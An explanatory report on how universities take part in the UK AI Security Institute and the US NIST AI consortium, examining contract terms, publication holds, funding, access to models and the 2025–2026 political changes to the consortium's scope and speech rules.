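# Universities in government AI safety institutes: consortium membership, research grants and testing work

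## What independent assessment requires and why governments turned to universities

Since 2023 the governments of the United Kingdom and the United States have each run an institute that tests advanced AI systems, and both have brought universities into the work. Some universities have joined a consortium under the US standards agency. Some academics hold research grants from the British institute, and others have worked inside an institute on loan. These arrangements can give academics money, computing power and closer access to the most capable systems than most could get alone, but they also make academics answerable to a second powerful party.

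An assessment is independent if neither the developer nor any other interested party can direct the assessors, silence them or punish them for the result. Most discussion of independence in AI concerns the developer, but a government that pays for the work or decides who may do it is also an interested party.

### Why outsiders want to test frontier models

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI system at or near the limit of what current technology can do. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text, code and other data. The models can write software, answer scientific questions or, as "agents", carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, make the leading models. A model that can find and repair a flaw in a program can usually also exploit it. Nobody can determine a model's abilities from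 its design, so someone has to test it.

Developers test their own models, but they have a financial stake in the launch and decide which results the public sees. Outside testers have neither problem. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) credits the British institute with identifying dozens of vulnerabilities through pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it. Outside tests are most useful at this stage because the developer can still fix faults or delay the launch.

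A university laboratory is least likely to have access to a model before its release, when only people invited by the developer can use it. After release, anyone can pay for access, but usually through the company's own service, which hides the model's inner workings and has terms of use that the company can enforce by closing an account. Researchers can avoid these restrictions by using open-weight models, whose developers publish the underlying files so that anyone can download, run and alter them, but these models lag behind the newest closed ones. The AI Security Institute compared the hacking abilities of open and closed models and found that two recent open ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

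Computing power and money are the other obstacles. Britain's AI Security Institute reports £66 million in funding per financial year and priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Few if any university groups can match that. A laboratory short of money and computing power will naturally look to the companies for research gifts, free use of their models or early access to new ones. A company can withdraw any of these without giving a reason. Even if it never asks for a favourable result, it can have some influence over a researcher who hopes to be invited again.

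### The two institutes

The British government founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, the month it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. It renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. AISI has more than 100 technical staff. They test leading models before and after release, advise ministers and allied governments, and study ways to make models safer. The institute has more than £15 million for grants to outside researchers.

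The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) created AISI but no longer houses it. Andy Burnham abolished DSIT after becoming Prime Minister in July 2026 and shared out its work. According to the Cabinet Office's fact sheet of 22 July, *Machinery of Government changes* (2026), responsibility for AISI passes to the Cabinet Office, which supports the Prime Minister. In September, ministers gave more detail in a letter that assigned AISI to the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, a new body that joins Number 10 to the core of the Cabinet Office, according to *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo* (Koopman, 2026).

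Two other documents could mislead readers about AISI's parent department. The institute's home page still listed DSIT as its parent in October 2026. The UK Space Agency's *Grant Funding Agreement*, a government grant template of August 2026, names the Secretary of State for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade as the paying party. The Space Agency is part of the business department but AISI is not, so the template does not show that AISI's grants moved there. Grants that AISI awarded through DSIT before the change carry the old department's name.

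The move brought the institute closer to the Prime Minister, though the two were already close. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. She then left both posts to become the institute's vice-chair and security adviser to the AI Taskforce, the group at the centre of government that leads on AI strategy, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

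The US government also announced its institute in November 2023. It placed the institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, re-established it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), so both governments had dropped "safety" from their institutes' names within four months. By October 2026 the American institute's name had changed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though CAISI is still a convenient short form.

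CAISI tests models and coordinates testing across the US government. It chairs a national security taskforce. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists founding members from the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, more than ten agencies had joined the taskforce. Universities take part in NIST's AI work mainly through a separate consortium, which NIST renamed in May 2026.

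It is now unclear who directs CAISI. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, according to *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026). In October the news site The Information reported a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. Six months earlier, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed the story, Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. An Associated Press story published in November by PBS News as *AP sources* (2026) adds that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. These accounts rely largely on unnamed officials, but they all indicate that CAISI, which sits within a standards agency, has come under closer political management.

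Neither institute can cover the field with its own staff. AISI's published research areas range from cyber attacks to how AI might influence people's beliefs, so it needs psychologists and social scientists as well as computer scientists. Universities employ such people, while AISI has to recruit on salaries below those in the private sector. Many of the specialists it attracts come from the companies whose products it tests. Its website lists senior alumni of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Some academics offer expertise without having had a career at an AI developer, which probably helps an institute whose findings have to persuade people outside government.

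Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise AISI against becoming a research funder because they want it to stay focused and avoid overstretching its technical staff. Their argument doesn't settle whether academics would be better off getting funding elsewhere.

### Independence from companies and independence from government

A government has its own interests in AI. It buys AI systems, seeks investment from AI companies and may want its own country's industry to win. When NIST announced the national security taskforce, it linked the taskforce's testing to the aim of maintaining American leadership in AI. Because of these interests, some true findings will be unwelcome to the people who pay for the testing, even when the testers are honest.

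An academic who moves from company money to government money may therefore gain independence from companies but lose some independence from government. The gain can also be smaller than it looks, because AISI depends on the companies' cooperation for early access. It describes its relations with them as close collaborations that support their safety decisions. If the institute has to be careful with developers to keep them willing to share, academics who work through it take on some of that caution, even if they have little contact with the companies themselves.

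Whether an academic "is independent" is therefore too broad a question. It is easier to answer when divided into six freedoms: to choose the question, get access, choose the method, publish the result, criticise the sponsor in public, and survive the loss of the sponsor. A researcher can have some of these without the others, and may have any of them when dealing with a company but lack it when dealing with a government.

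**Choosing the question.** A tester may answer the sponsor's question honestly and still leave a more important one unexamined. A company controls the question when it pays for research on how well its filters block dangerous requests but not for research on whether it should have released the model. A government controls it by setting research priorities. The seven examples of research areas on AISI's website include cyber misuse, safeguards and the control of AI systems that do not behave as intended, but not discrimination or copyright. Academics can still study both, but they may have to find funding and access elsewhere.

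**Getting access.** Companies can keep outside testers away from a model by refusing them access or never inviting them. Kelly (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that Anthropic had declined to submit a model to AISI twice within a month. The second refusal, in September 2026, was not the company's decision alone. The White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from the British testers until a US review, according to a Politico story cited in Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The Trump administration later dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which cited the Telegraph. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against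 growing AI risks* (2026) confirmed that AISI was evaluating the latest models.

In this episode, a government that was not paying the testers clearly controlled access. An earlier sign of such control came in July, when *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) described the administration as dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. If a foreign government can interrupt a state institute's work, a university that relies on that institute for access can lose it for the same reason.

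Independent testers need to choose their own methods, because access to a model is of little use if someone else decides what they may do with it. A company can limit the number of queries, supply only a version with its safeguards switched on, or allow a few days for work that needs weeks. A government could insist on its own tests, or keep its best ones secret so that nobody outside can check them. Several national institutes and independent evaluators already use Inspect, AISI's testing software, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think it could become the industry standard. A shared tool of this kind does not restrict researchers, because anyone can read and change the code. It would begin to restrict them if a government made using it with a fixed set of tests a condition of funding.

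**Publishing the result.** Companies can require confidentiality, review drafts before publication or hold a paper until after the product launches. Governments can classify findings, write confidentiality into a grant or stop publishing. CAISI has stopped publishing its research, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), ABC News' version of the same Associated Press story.

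In Britain, by contrast, the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to Prime Minister Burnham on 29 November, and his office published the letter the next day. The institute warned that current safety techniques have significant limitations and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). But Burnham was arguing for an international agreement on AI at the time, and the warning helped his case. A finding that embarrassed ministers, or one that the institute wanted to publish against their wishes, would be a harder test of its independence.

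Researchers may be free to publish all their measurements but not to say publicly that the sponsor behaved badly. A company can put a ban on disparagement into a contract or leave a critic off its next list of testers. A government can apply civil service rules to people who work inside it and grant terms to people who do not. The UK Space Agency's grant template, for instance, defines "Publication" to include the recipient's comments about the agency, so the agreement's other conditions can apply to those comments. Much of the pressure does not depend on written terms, because academics who expect to apply for another grant have a reason to avoid criticising the sponsor.

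**Independent assessment needs to survive the loss of its sponsor.** Companies can end a research programme or retire the model a study depends on, after which nobody can repeat the experiment. Governments also lose interest and reorganise. DSIT lasted less than three and a half years, and Koopman found that nearly two months after its abolition some of its staff were still waiting to learn where they would work. In *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance*, a consultant who works closely with the government told Ball (2026) that he had given up on getting anything done before September or October. AISI survived under a new parent department, but a research group cannot count on that. A professor with a permanent post, a second funder and a copy of the data can finish a study after the sponsor has gone, while a junior researcher whose whole salary comes from the grant probably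 cannot.

### Three routes into the work

Universities work with the institutes in three ways, each of which puts the academic in a different legal position. A university can join the NIST consortium by signing a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA) and work with NIST and the other members, including AI companies. Under a grant, AISI pays for a research project while the academic stays at the university, bound by a grant agreement with the British government. Under a secondment, a university lends an employee to an institute, usually for a fixed period, to work inside the government's team.

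## What a university agreed to when it joined the US consortium

The NIST consortium started in February 2024 as the AI Safety Institute Consortium. It brought together companies, universities, nonprofits and public bodies to help the US government work out how to test AI systems. The Department of Commerce's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces First-Ever Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety* called it the largest collection of testing teams to date.

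To join, an organisation had to sign a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), under which a federal laboratory can contribute staff, buildings and equipment, but not money, to joint research with an outside partner. NIST issued its template for the consortium in December 2023. In *A USAISI Workshop*, NIST advisers Tabassi and Taylor told prospective members that "everyone signs the same one", so a university accepted the same terms as OpenAI or Google. NIST could admit an organisation under a separate agreement only if the law barred it from signing a CRADA.

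### How NIST chose the members

NIST invited applications on 2 November 2023, three days after President Biden signed an executive order that gave the agency many AI tasks. NIST's call, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), was open to any organisation with expertise, products, data or models to offer. Applicants wrote a letter describing the role they wanted, their expertise and the tools or data they would bring. NIST said it would select from the complete letters on a "first come, first served" basis.

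NIST received over 600 letters by the middle of January 2024 (NIST, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs*, 2023) and chose about 200 organisations (Crouse, *NIST Establishes AI Safety Consortium*, 2024). Some universities presented their admission as recognition of merit. Texas A&M University's *Making AI Safer* (2024), for example, says members were chosen for their ability to deliver the necessary research. The call set out a process closer to first come, first served, although NIST still had to judge whether each letter was complete and relevant.

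Admitting applicants in the order they apply gives officials less opportunity to keep out critics, and the first membership list does not suggest that they tried. It includes the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, alongside Anthropic, Meta and Palantir. Crouse noticed that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, was missing. Its absence alone does not show that NIST turned it down, because the list does not show who applied.

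NIST's (2024) inaugural list has 225 entries, of which 38, or about one in six, are universities, colleges or their research units. Some universities joined as a whole and others through a single centre. Buffalo and Oklahoma each appear twice because two of their units joined separately. The University of Illinois initially joined as a provisional member, according to the Grainger College of Engineering's *Information and Intelligence Group Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium*. The consortium had more than 290 members by December 2024.

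### The five working groups

NIST divided the consortium's work among five groups. The first worked on risk management for generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. It built on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that develop or use AI. A group on synthetic content worked on ways to label, authenticate and detect AI-made material, including deepfakes.

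The capability evaluations group worked on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for measuring what a model can do, and on environments for running them. It paid particular attention to abilities that could cause harm. Another group worked on guidelines for red-teaming, the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The safety and security group worked on managing the dangers of powerful general-purpose models. Texas A&M said this work included stress tests of models that might pose security risks.

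NIST originally proposed four groups, according to Tabassi and Taylor's slides, with red-teaming as part of the evaluation group and a separate group on "society and technology". By the time the consortium was running, it had a separate red-teaming group but none for society and technology. The official call had included research on how people understand and use AI, and the University at Albany had listed this area among its interests. A social scientist could still join one of the five groups, but would have had to fit such questions into a programme organised around other subjects.

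The White House had largely set that programme. In a June 2024 presentation, *AI Innovation Lab*, Tabassi (2024) described the working groups as a way to carry out parts of the executive order. The order gave NIST until 26 July 2024 to publish red-teaming guidelines and a version of its risk framework for generative AI. Universities could choose which groups to join and argue about methods within them, but had much less influence over which questions the consortium took up.

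### What members paid and who made the decisions

Under clause 3.5 of the contract, a member owed $1,000 a year and an "intellectual contribution". The fee is negligible for a university, so the main commitment was staff time. *Ohio State joins federal consortium advising on AI security* names a lead investigator and ten other academics from the university for the working groups. The University of South Dakota put one professor, KC Santosh, in four groups. Clause 3.3 ruled out any NIST money for members, so their universities or other funders had to pay for that time.

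The lack of NIST funding probably favoured large companies. A company can assign full-time staff to a working group whose guidance may affect its products, while a professor has to fit the meetings around teaching and funded research. Members signed identical contracts but did not have equal capacity to prepare drafts, run tests or attend every discussion.

But the same clause also protected academics, because membership, unlike a grant, came with no money that NIST could threaten to withdraw. Some universities depended on the government in other ways. According to the University of Maryland's *UMD Joins National Consortium Dedicated to Improving AI Trustworthiness and Safety*, two of its units led its work in the consortium. One had started the year before with a $20 million grant from the National Science Foundation and NIST, and the other was a Defense Department research centre. Researchers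 there might have worried about offending an agency that funded them, even though the funding did not come through the consortium contract.

Clauses 3.6 and 3.7 gave NIST the final say over the working groups and the consortium's decisions. Many standards bodies let their members vote on what to adopt, but this consortium's members could only advise and persuade. Mike Rayo, Ohio State's lead investigator, accurately described the role as providing input that would help the institute write guidance. The University at Buffalo's *UB joins federal government-led effort to boost AI safety* (2024) quotes the engineering dean, who expected faculty to work beside companies and officials to establish standards for generations. The contract gave them no power to establish standards.

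There was a good case for letting NIST make the final decisions, because universities were a minority in the consortium and companies with a commercial interest in the guidance could have outvoted them. A public agency can overrule those companies when the evidence supports the academics, but the contract gave the academics no vote to stop NIST from overruling them too.

### When members could publish results

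Clause 4.5 required members to hold back their results from the consortium's work until NIST published the collective results. It also allowed 30 days to check for proprietary information, such as trade secrets. The restriction applied to companies as well as universities, which gave academics some protection. A developer could not advertise one favourable result from a joint study while the other members were still working on the rest. Joint publication also gives members time to find errors in each other's work.

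The drawback for a university is that NIST controls when findings are published. Academics normally decide when a finding is ready. A delay can be serious if the finding concerns a test that people are about to use, and a doctoral student may need the paper to finish a degree or apply for a job.

NIST can run a consortium without a hold on publishing results like the one in clause 4.5. It has published an example contract for consortia at its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, where companies and officials build and document security systems together. The example has nearly the same rules on amendments and exit but no hold on publishing. Tabassi and Taylor directed prospective members to it as an illustration of the kind of agreement they would sign, so a university that had read only the example would not have expected the hold.

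The hold also fits poorly with NIST's promise, in the call for members, that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent". Tabassi and Taylor promised openness only "where possible". Under the contract, the public would eventually see collective results, but not necessarily the disagreements that preceded them or the drafts that NIST rejected.

Clause 4.6 excluded tests of specific models from the consortium's work if the tests might raise national security concerns. Members could still work on methods for such tests, and in 2024 some studied how to measure whether a model could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. But a university in that group had no right to take part when the government applied the methods to a sensitive model. The clause did not stop the university from testing a public model in its own laboratory, outside the consortium.

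Under clause 5.1, inventions from the consortium's work went into the public domain, so neither universities nor companies could patent them. This is mostly an advantage for research on testing, because no member could charge its critics to use a jointly developed test. The clause was less suitable for universities that hoped to sell their discoveries. In the University of South Dakota's *USD Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium Dedicated to AI Safety*, Santosh offered the consortium "proprietary algorithms" from the university's research. Under the cybersecurity example, members keep ownership of equipment and software they bring in, but not of inventions from the joint work.

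Clause 7.5 contained a short public statement that NIST had approved in advance. The University of Southern California (USC) posted it almost word for word, including the sentence that NIST does not endorse any product used in the consortium. In 2024, universities also wrote much fuller press releases about their membership. Under the amended 2026 contract, members may say nothing publicly about the consortium beyond a revised version of the statement, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*.

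### Changing the contract and leaving it

Clause 6.1 allowed NIST to propose amendments, which members had to accept or face termination of their agreement. NIST used this power in 2026, when it required existing members to sign an amendment. NIST had to keep the terms identical for everyone, so a university could not negotiate an exception for academic publishing.

A member could leave for any reason, including an amendment it disliked, by giving 30 days' notice under clause 6.2. NIST could also end the agreement on 30 days' notice, as in the cybersecurity example, so in principle it could remove a university that had embarrassed it. The university would lose its place in the working groups and its access to unpublished drafts, but no research funding under the contract. That is a milder punishment than cancelling a grant, though it could still matter to an academic whose research depended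 on contact with the other members.

### A worked example: the misleading benchmark

Suppose a university team joins the capability evaluations group while the group is drafting a benchmark of hacking ability, a set of puzzles in which a model has to find a flaw in a program. The team discovers that solutions to many of the puzzles are already on the web. It concludes that the benchmark is misleading, because a model could get a high score by memorising the solutions during training, without being able to break into an unfamiliar system.

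The main advantage of membership is that the team can tell the rest of the working group at once, so the group can replace the puzzles before anyone relies on them. If other members disagree, NIST decides whether to repair the benchmark, abandon it or keep it as it is.

Suppose NIST keeps the benchmark and publishes the collective results in November. Clause 4.5 prevents the team from publishing its finding before then, because the finding came from the consortium's work. From November the team can publish, even if its paper contradicts NIST's new guidance, because the 30-day check is for proprietary information and gives nobody a right to remove criticism. By then the team will have waited eight months, and its warning will come out no earlier than the benchmark.

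If NIST listens to the team and abandons the benchmark, the public would benefit, but the team could be worse off because there might then be no collective publication to end its wait to publish. The team would need NIST's agreement to publish, or at least a lawyer's opinion that the clause no longer applied. Other researchers could make the same mistake in their own benchmarks because nobody had told them about the first one.

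The contract does not cover the university's other research. A colleague outside the consortium could publish a paper in April showing that models have memorised the answers to existing public benchmarks. Members of the team could write that paper too if they used public benchmarks and did the work outside the consortium. They could also publish on AI law, criticise a developer's latest model or study a question that NIST had declined to take up.

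It is hard to prove that a professor's own research is separate from her consortium work. She will bring what she learned in a working group to her other studies, and NIST or another member might suspect that her paper presents a consortium result as independent work. The safest course is to decide before a study starts whether it belongs to the consortium, and then to keep the data, code and records for the two kinds of work separate. Universities do this routinely when a researcher has more than one sponsor, but it takes effort, and a cautious researcher may drop a legitimate paper to avoid a dispute.

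If the team gave notice in March, it would leave the consortium by the end of April. It could then start new research without NIST controlling when the results were published, and it could ignore later amendments to the contract. NIST would probably still control when the March finding could be published, because the team made it while the agreement was in force. A careful university would ask NIST for written permission before publishing it. The team would also give up its chance to fix the benchmark as a member.

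A public draft would help the team more than resigning would. NIST released several AI documents for public comment in April 2024, according to Tabassi. If NIST did the same with the benchmark, any outsider could test the draft and publish the problem immediately. The team's own earlier results might still be under the hold, but the public would no longer depend on them to learn of the problem.

### What universities brought and what the groups produced

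Universities offered a wider range of skills than the AI companies were likely to have. USC proposed to bring methods from aviation and nuclear safety, where engineers have long had to show that a system is safe before people depend on it. It also offered its research on misinformation and its experience running DETERLab, a shared facility for cybersecurity experiments that more than 1,000 research teams had used. Blumenthal's *USC Viterbi Announces Participation in Department of Commerce Consortium* names Yolanda Gil, a computer scientist, as the leader of the university's part.

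Albany offered supercomputing and a centre that had run red-team exercises for governments and companies on four continents (Nolan, 2024, *UAlbany Partners on New U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium*). Texas A&M assembled researchers from eight parts of the university, including public health and architecture. These were offers made at the time of joining, and they do not show how much the working groups used.

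Members first met in person in early December 2024, at the University of Maryland. NIST dates the meeting to 7 December. *BABL AI Senior Consultant Borhane Blili-Hamelin Participates in NIST's AI Safety Institute* (Werner, 2024) gives 3 December and describes a members-only event with an option to join online. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* lists three main developments that members presented.

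One presentation covered findings on a voluntary template that organisations could use to report how they manage the risks of generative AI. The second covered another group of members' work on improving tests for chemical and biological misuse. That group looked at how to assess a model's abilities, describe the people who might misuse it and design the evaluation. The third presentation covered the difficulty of preventing deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

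This preparatory work was useful, but none of the three was a finished test or a finding about a named model. The modest output does not show that the arrangement had failed, because ten months is a short time to organise nearly 300 volunteers, many of them competitors. It does mean that by the end of 2024 there was little evidence of how NIST would treat an unwelcome result, and nobody had yet seen clause 4.5 applied to a finding like the one in the example.

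NIST published some later results under its own name and credited the consortium as a whole. In August 2025, for example, it published ways of classifying the tools that AI agents use, such as web browsers and programming software, and said the consortium's expertise had helped shape them (NIST, 2025). Readers cannot tell from this collective credit whether the ideas came from a university or from a company that sells agents.

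### No access to unreleased models

Joining the consortium did not give a university access to unreleased models, even those of companies in the same working group, such as OpenAI. The call for members invited contributions of models, data and expertise, so a company could contribute a model to a joint project, but other members had no right to demand one.

The institute obtained that access for itself through separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, signed in August 2024. These gave it access to new models before and after their release, according to ExecutiveGov's *US AI Safety Institute Inks Research & Testing Agreements With OpenAI, Anthropic*. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute would test the company's models before widespread deployment, as reported in Campus Technology's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute Announces Research Collaboration with Anthropic and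 OpenAI* (2024).

This matched the division of labour that Elizabeth Kelly, then the institute's director, had presented alongside Tabassi in June. Government staff would test frontier models directly and give the developers feedback, and the consortium would support that work. An academic could therefore help design a test that the institute later ran on an unreleased model, without seeing the model or having a right to learn the result.

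## How the US consortium's terms and membership changed in 2025 and 2026

The contract that universities signed in 2024 let NIST propose new terms and end the membership of any member that refused them. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and by March NIST was using the contract to pass the new administration's priorities on to members. A larger revision in 2026 gave the consortium a new name, new working groups and strict rules on what members could say in public.

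### The March 2025 agreement

The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI and to support AI development rooted in "free speech and human flourishing", according to The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper. Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order calling for AI systems free from "ideological bias or engineered social agendas".

In March NIST issued a revised consortium agreement. Wired first reported its contents, and *AI Bias is Not Ideological. It's Science* (Smith, 2025) summarised that report. NIST now wanted its partners to prioritise "reducing ideological bias, to enable human flourishing and economic competitiveness", wording that included a phrase from a party's election platform of less than a year earlier. NIST also removed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" from the list of skills it expected of members.

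The earlier agreement encouraged researchers to find and correct biases related to gender, race, age or wealth, according to the Australian trade magazine B&T. The new one dropped this language and a reference to developing tools that identify misinformation.

Members could still study fairness outside the consortium, but NIST decided what the working groups inside it did. A university that had joined to work on fairness now had to persuade NIST officials to take up a subject they had just removed from the consortium's terms.

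Smith objects, as her title indicates, that bias in AI is a scientific matter. The usual tests support her. To find out whether a model treats men and women differently when it screens job applications, a researcher can write pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's first name and compare the scores. If the women's applications score lower, the researcher has measured a difference that doesn't depend on the researcher's politics.

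The administration's supporters could reply that values enter earlier, when someone decides which groups to compare and how large a gap counts as unfair, and that researchers should also measure whether a model leans towards one political party. Both points are reasonable, but they support adding a test of political slant and don't explain why NIST should stop asking for expertise in fairness. "Ideological bias" is also much vaguer than a gap in scores between two groups, so officials have more room to decide which findings count.

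Biden's order had set most of the first working groups' tasks, so political direction of the consortium predates Trump. Whitford (2025), in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics*, notes that NIST has long guarded its reputation as apolitical but that tensions between science and politics are not new there. The contract gave both administrations the same power to direct the consortium's work. Universities accepted it when they agreed with most of the programme, and they had no separate protection when the programme changed.

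### The new name and its reasons

NIST stopped using the word "safety" for the consortium well before it changed the official name. *Advancing Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2025), a NIST fact sheet from June, calls it "an AI R&D consortium with over 290 members". In July the White House published America's AI Action Plan, which has more than 90 policy recommendations, over 25 of which name NIST. One was to convene the "NIST AI Consortium" and develop a science of measuring AI. Another was to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which the consortium's first working group had built on.

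In slides dated 27 March 2026, NIST (2026) listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among the resources it would produce to advance the administration's priorities. On 29 May, it announced the consortium's new name, the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium.

NIST said in the announcement that the new name reflected broader goals. The consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. Its work would include building up the field of AI evaluation, investing in science that uses AI and promoting the use of American AI technology. NIST cited Trump's January 2025 order and the Action Plan as authority for the change. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* describes the change as a continued shift away from safety.

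Existing members had to sign an amendment but did not have to reapply. In the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, NIST (2026) wrote only that members "may be asked" to sign amendments reflecting the consortium's "refocused direction". But NIST sent a draft amendment to every original member whose agreement was still active.

### The six task groups

Six task groups replaced the five working groups of 2024. One prepares early versions of technical standards, called "zero drafts", for testing whether an AI system meets its design requirements and is good enough for its intended use. NIST collects contributions from interested people, makes each draft as thorough as it can, and passes it to the private bodies that set standards. Another group writes templates for documenting data sets, models and tests.

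A third group works on annotation, the labelling of AI outputs by people or software so that researchers can score them. ARIA, a NIST programme that assesses the risks and effects of AI systems, will use these labels. The evaluation methods group looks for gaps and open questions across AI testing. It probably suits university researchers best, because it can question methods that other groups take for granted.

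The BENGAL (Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations) group works with IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services. It studies misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack. NIST also restarted the group on chemical and biological security, the only one of the six groups that NIST describes as carried over from the old consortium.

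Bias and misinformation are still research topics despite the deletions of March 2025, but the research is now meant for different users. BENGAL's stated goal is to let intelligence analysts use language models with confidence. Although the group's description includes the word "misinformation", the group would have little use for academic research on how false claims spread among voters.

The consortium no longer has separate groups for red-teaming, synthetic content, or the safety of powerful general-purpose models. BENGAL covers part of the red-teaming work, and a separate NIST programme still tests ways to detect AI-generated text, images and sound. The safety group has no obvious successor outside chemistry and biology, and CAISI is now responsible for much of its work.

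### The case for the new scope and against it

NIST's best argument for the new scope is that it suits the agency's mission, which is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness through measurement and standards. Schlenoff (2026), who runs NIST's AI research and standards division, makes this argument most fully in *The Evolving AI Landscape & NIST's AI Initiatives*. He presents trustworthy measurement as one of the things the United States needs to increase adoption and lead in AI. Companies hesitate to buy systems they cannot check. Good tests would let them tell reliable products from unreliable ones, so the reliable ones would sell.

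On this view a university loses little, because a sound method for measuring error is equally useful to a buyer, a seller and a critic. Schlenoff's slides also list maturing the science of measurement for "trustworthy and responsible AI" as one of the consortium's goals, though NIST had removed those words from the skills list a year earlier. At least some of the agency's scientists seem to think their work is much the same, only described differently.

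But the new aims make NIST a less neutral judge. Suppose a member finds that a popular American model gives less reliable answers than a foreign one. The consortium should welcome that result because it exists to measure AI, but its aim of promoting American technology gives it a reason not to. NIST has the final say in the consortium's decisions, so the body that settles disputes has a conflict of interest. Schlenoff calls NIST a neutral convener of people with different views, but the seven organisations he quotes to support the claim that its AI work is valued are all companies or trade associations.

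NIST warns on its page for applicants that the programme's activities may change with "current NIST and U.S. Government priorities". A doctoral project takes about five years, longer than a presidential term, so a student whose thesis depends on a task group cannot be sure the group will last until she finishes.

On 29 September 2026 the president signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). It directs agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" on websites and in policy documents, according to Giella (2026) in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. The order changes the term but keeps the existing legal definition of AI. By 20 October NIST's page for consortium applicants had adopted the new term and was inviting experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology" to join, though the consortium's name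 still included AI.

The skills listed on that page are a better guide to NIST's interests than the new vocabulary. They include governance, explainability, psychometrics and economic analysis, so the consortium still has room for social scientists. NIST dropped safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, fairness and red-teaming from the 2023 list and added security vulnerabilities.

### What members may say in public

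The 2026 amendment restricted members most in what they may say. NIST explained the rules in a Q&A on 29 July. A member may publish one paragraph about the consortium, saying that it is collaborating with NIST to establish "a new measurement science" that will promote "innovative and secure development and use of AI". The rest of the paragraph is a disclaimer that NIST does not evaluate or endorse commercial products, and a reference to the official notices.

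NIST then writes that "any further public statements should not be made" and that it will take "appropriate action" if it learns of any. It does not specify the action, but the obvious penalty would be ending the membership, which the original contract let NIST do on 30 days' notice.

When asked whether a member could write on LinkedIn that it was excited to belong to the consortium, NIST replied with the approved paragraph, so apparently the member could not. Members may reshare material on social media, but "only if the original source is NIST". Read literally, this allows a university to share NIST's announcement of the new name but not FedScoop's article about it, which says that the consortium's work has been hard to track.

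Anyone planning an "external piece", such as an opinion article, should send the draft to NIST. The consortium's staff will then arrange for the agency's public affairs office "to review and clear the request".

Clause 7.5 of the 2023 contract already contained a paragraph that NIST had approved in advance, which suggests that NIST expected some control over other statements from the start. But universities treated the paragraph as a minimum, and the press releases that Ohio State, Texas A&M and others issued on joining would go well beyond the maximum that the 2026 rules set.

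Several important points remain unclear:

- **The subject of an external piece.** NIST does not limit the clearance rule to writing about the consortium. The surrounding questions are all about publicity for it, so the narrow reading is more natural. On the broad reading, a professor would have to submit an article about AI and copyright that never mentioned NIST.
- **Whether clearance is compulsory.** The question was whether a formal process exists, and NIST answered yes and asked members to forward their drafts. That could describe a service or a duty. Since NIST forbids further statements about the consortium, clearance is probably the only way to make one.
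- **Who is bound.** The member is usually the university, which employs thousands of people with no part in the consortium. NIST requires the agreement to name every participant, even those who help only briefly or never deal with NIST. It would be sensible to apply the speech rules to those people alone, but NIST does not say so.
- **Research papers.** A paper normally explains where its data came from and who took part in the work. If the study was a consortium project, an honest methods section would say more about the consortium than the approved paragraph does.

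NIST gives no deadline for its review, no grounds for refusing clearance and no way to appeal. The amended contract may settle some of these questions, and NIST says it will make the template available to qualifying applicants. A university's lawyers should ask for written answers before they sign, especially about external pieces.

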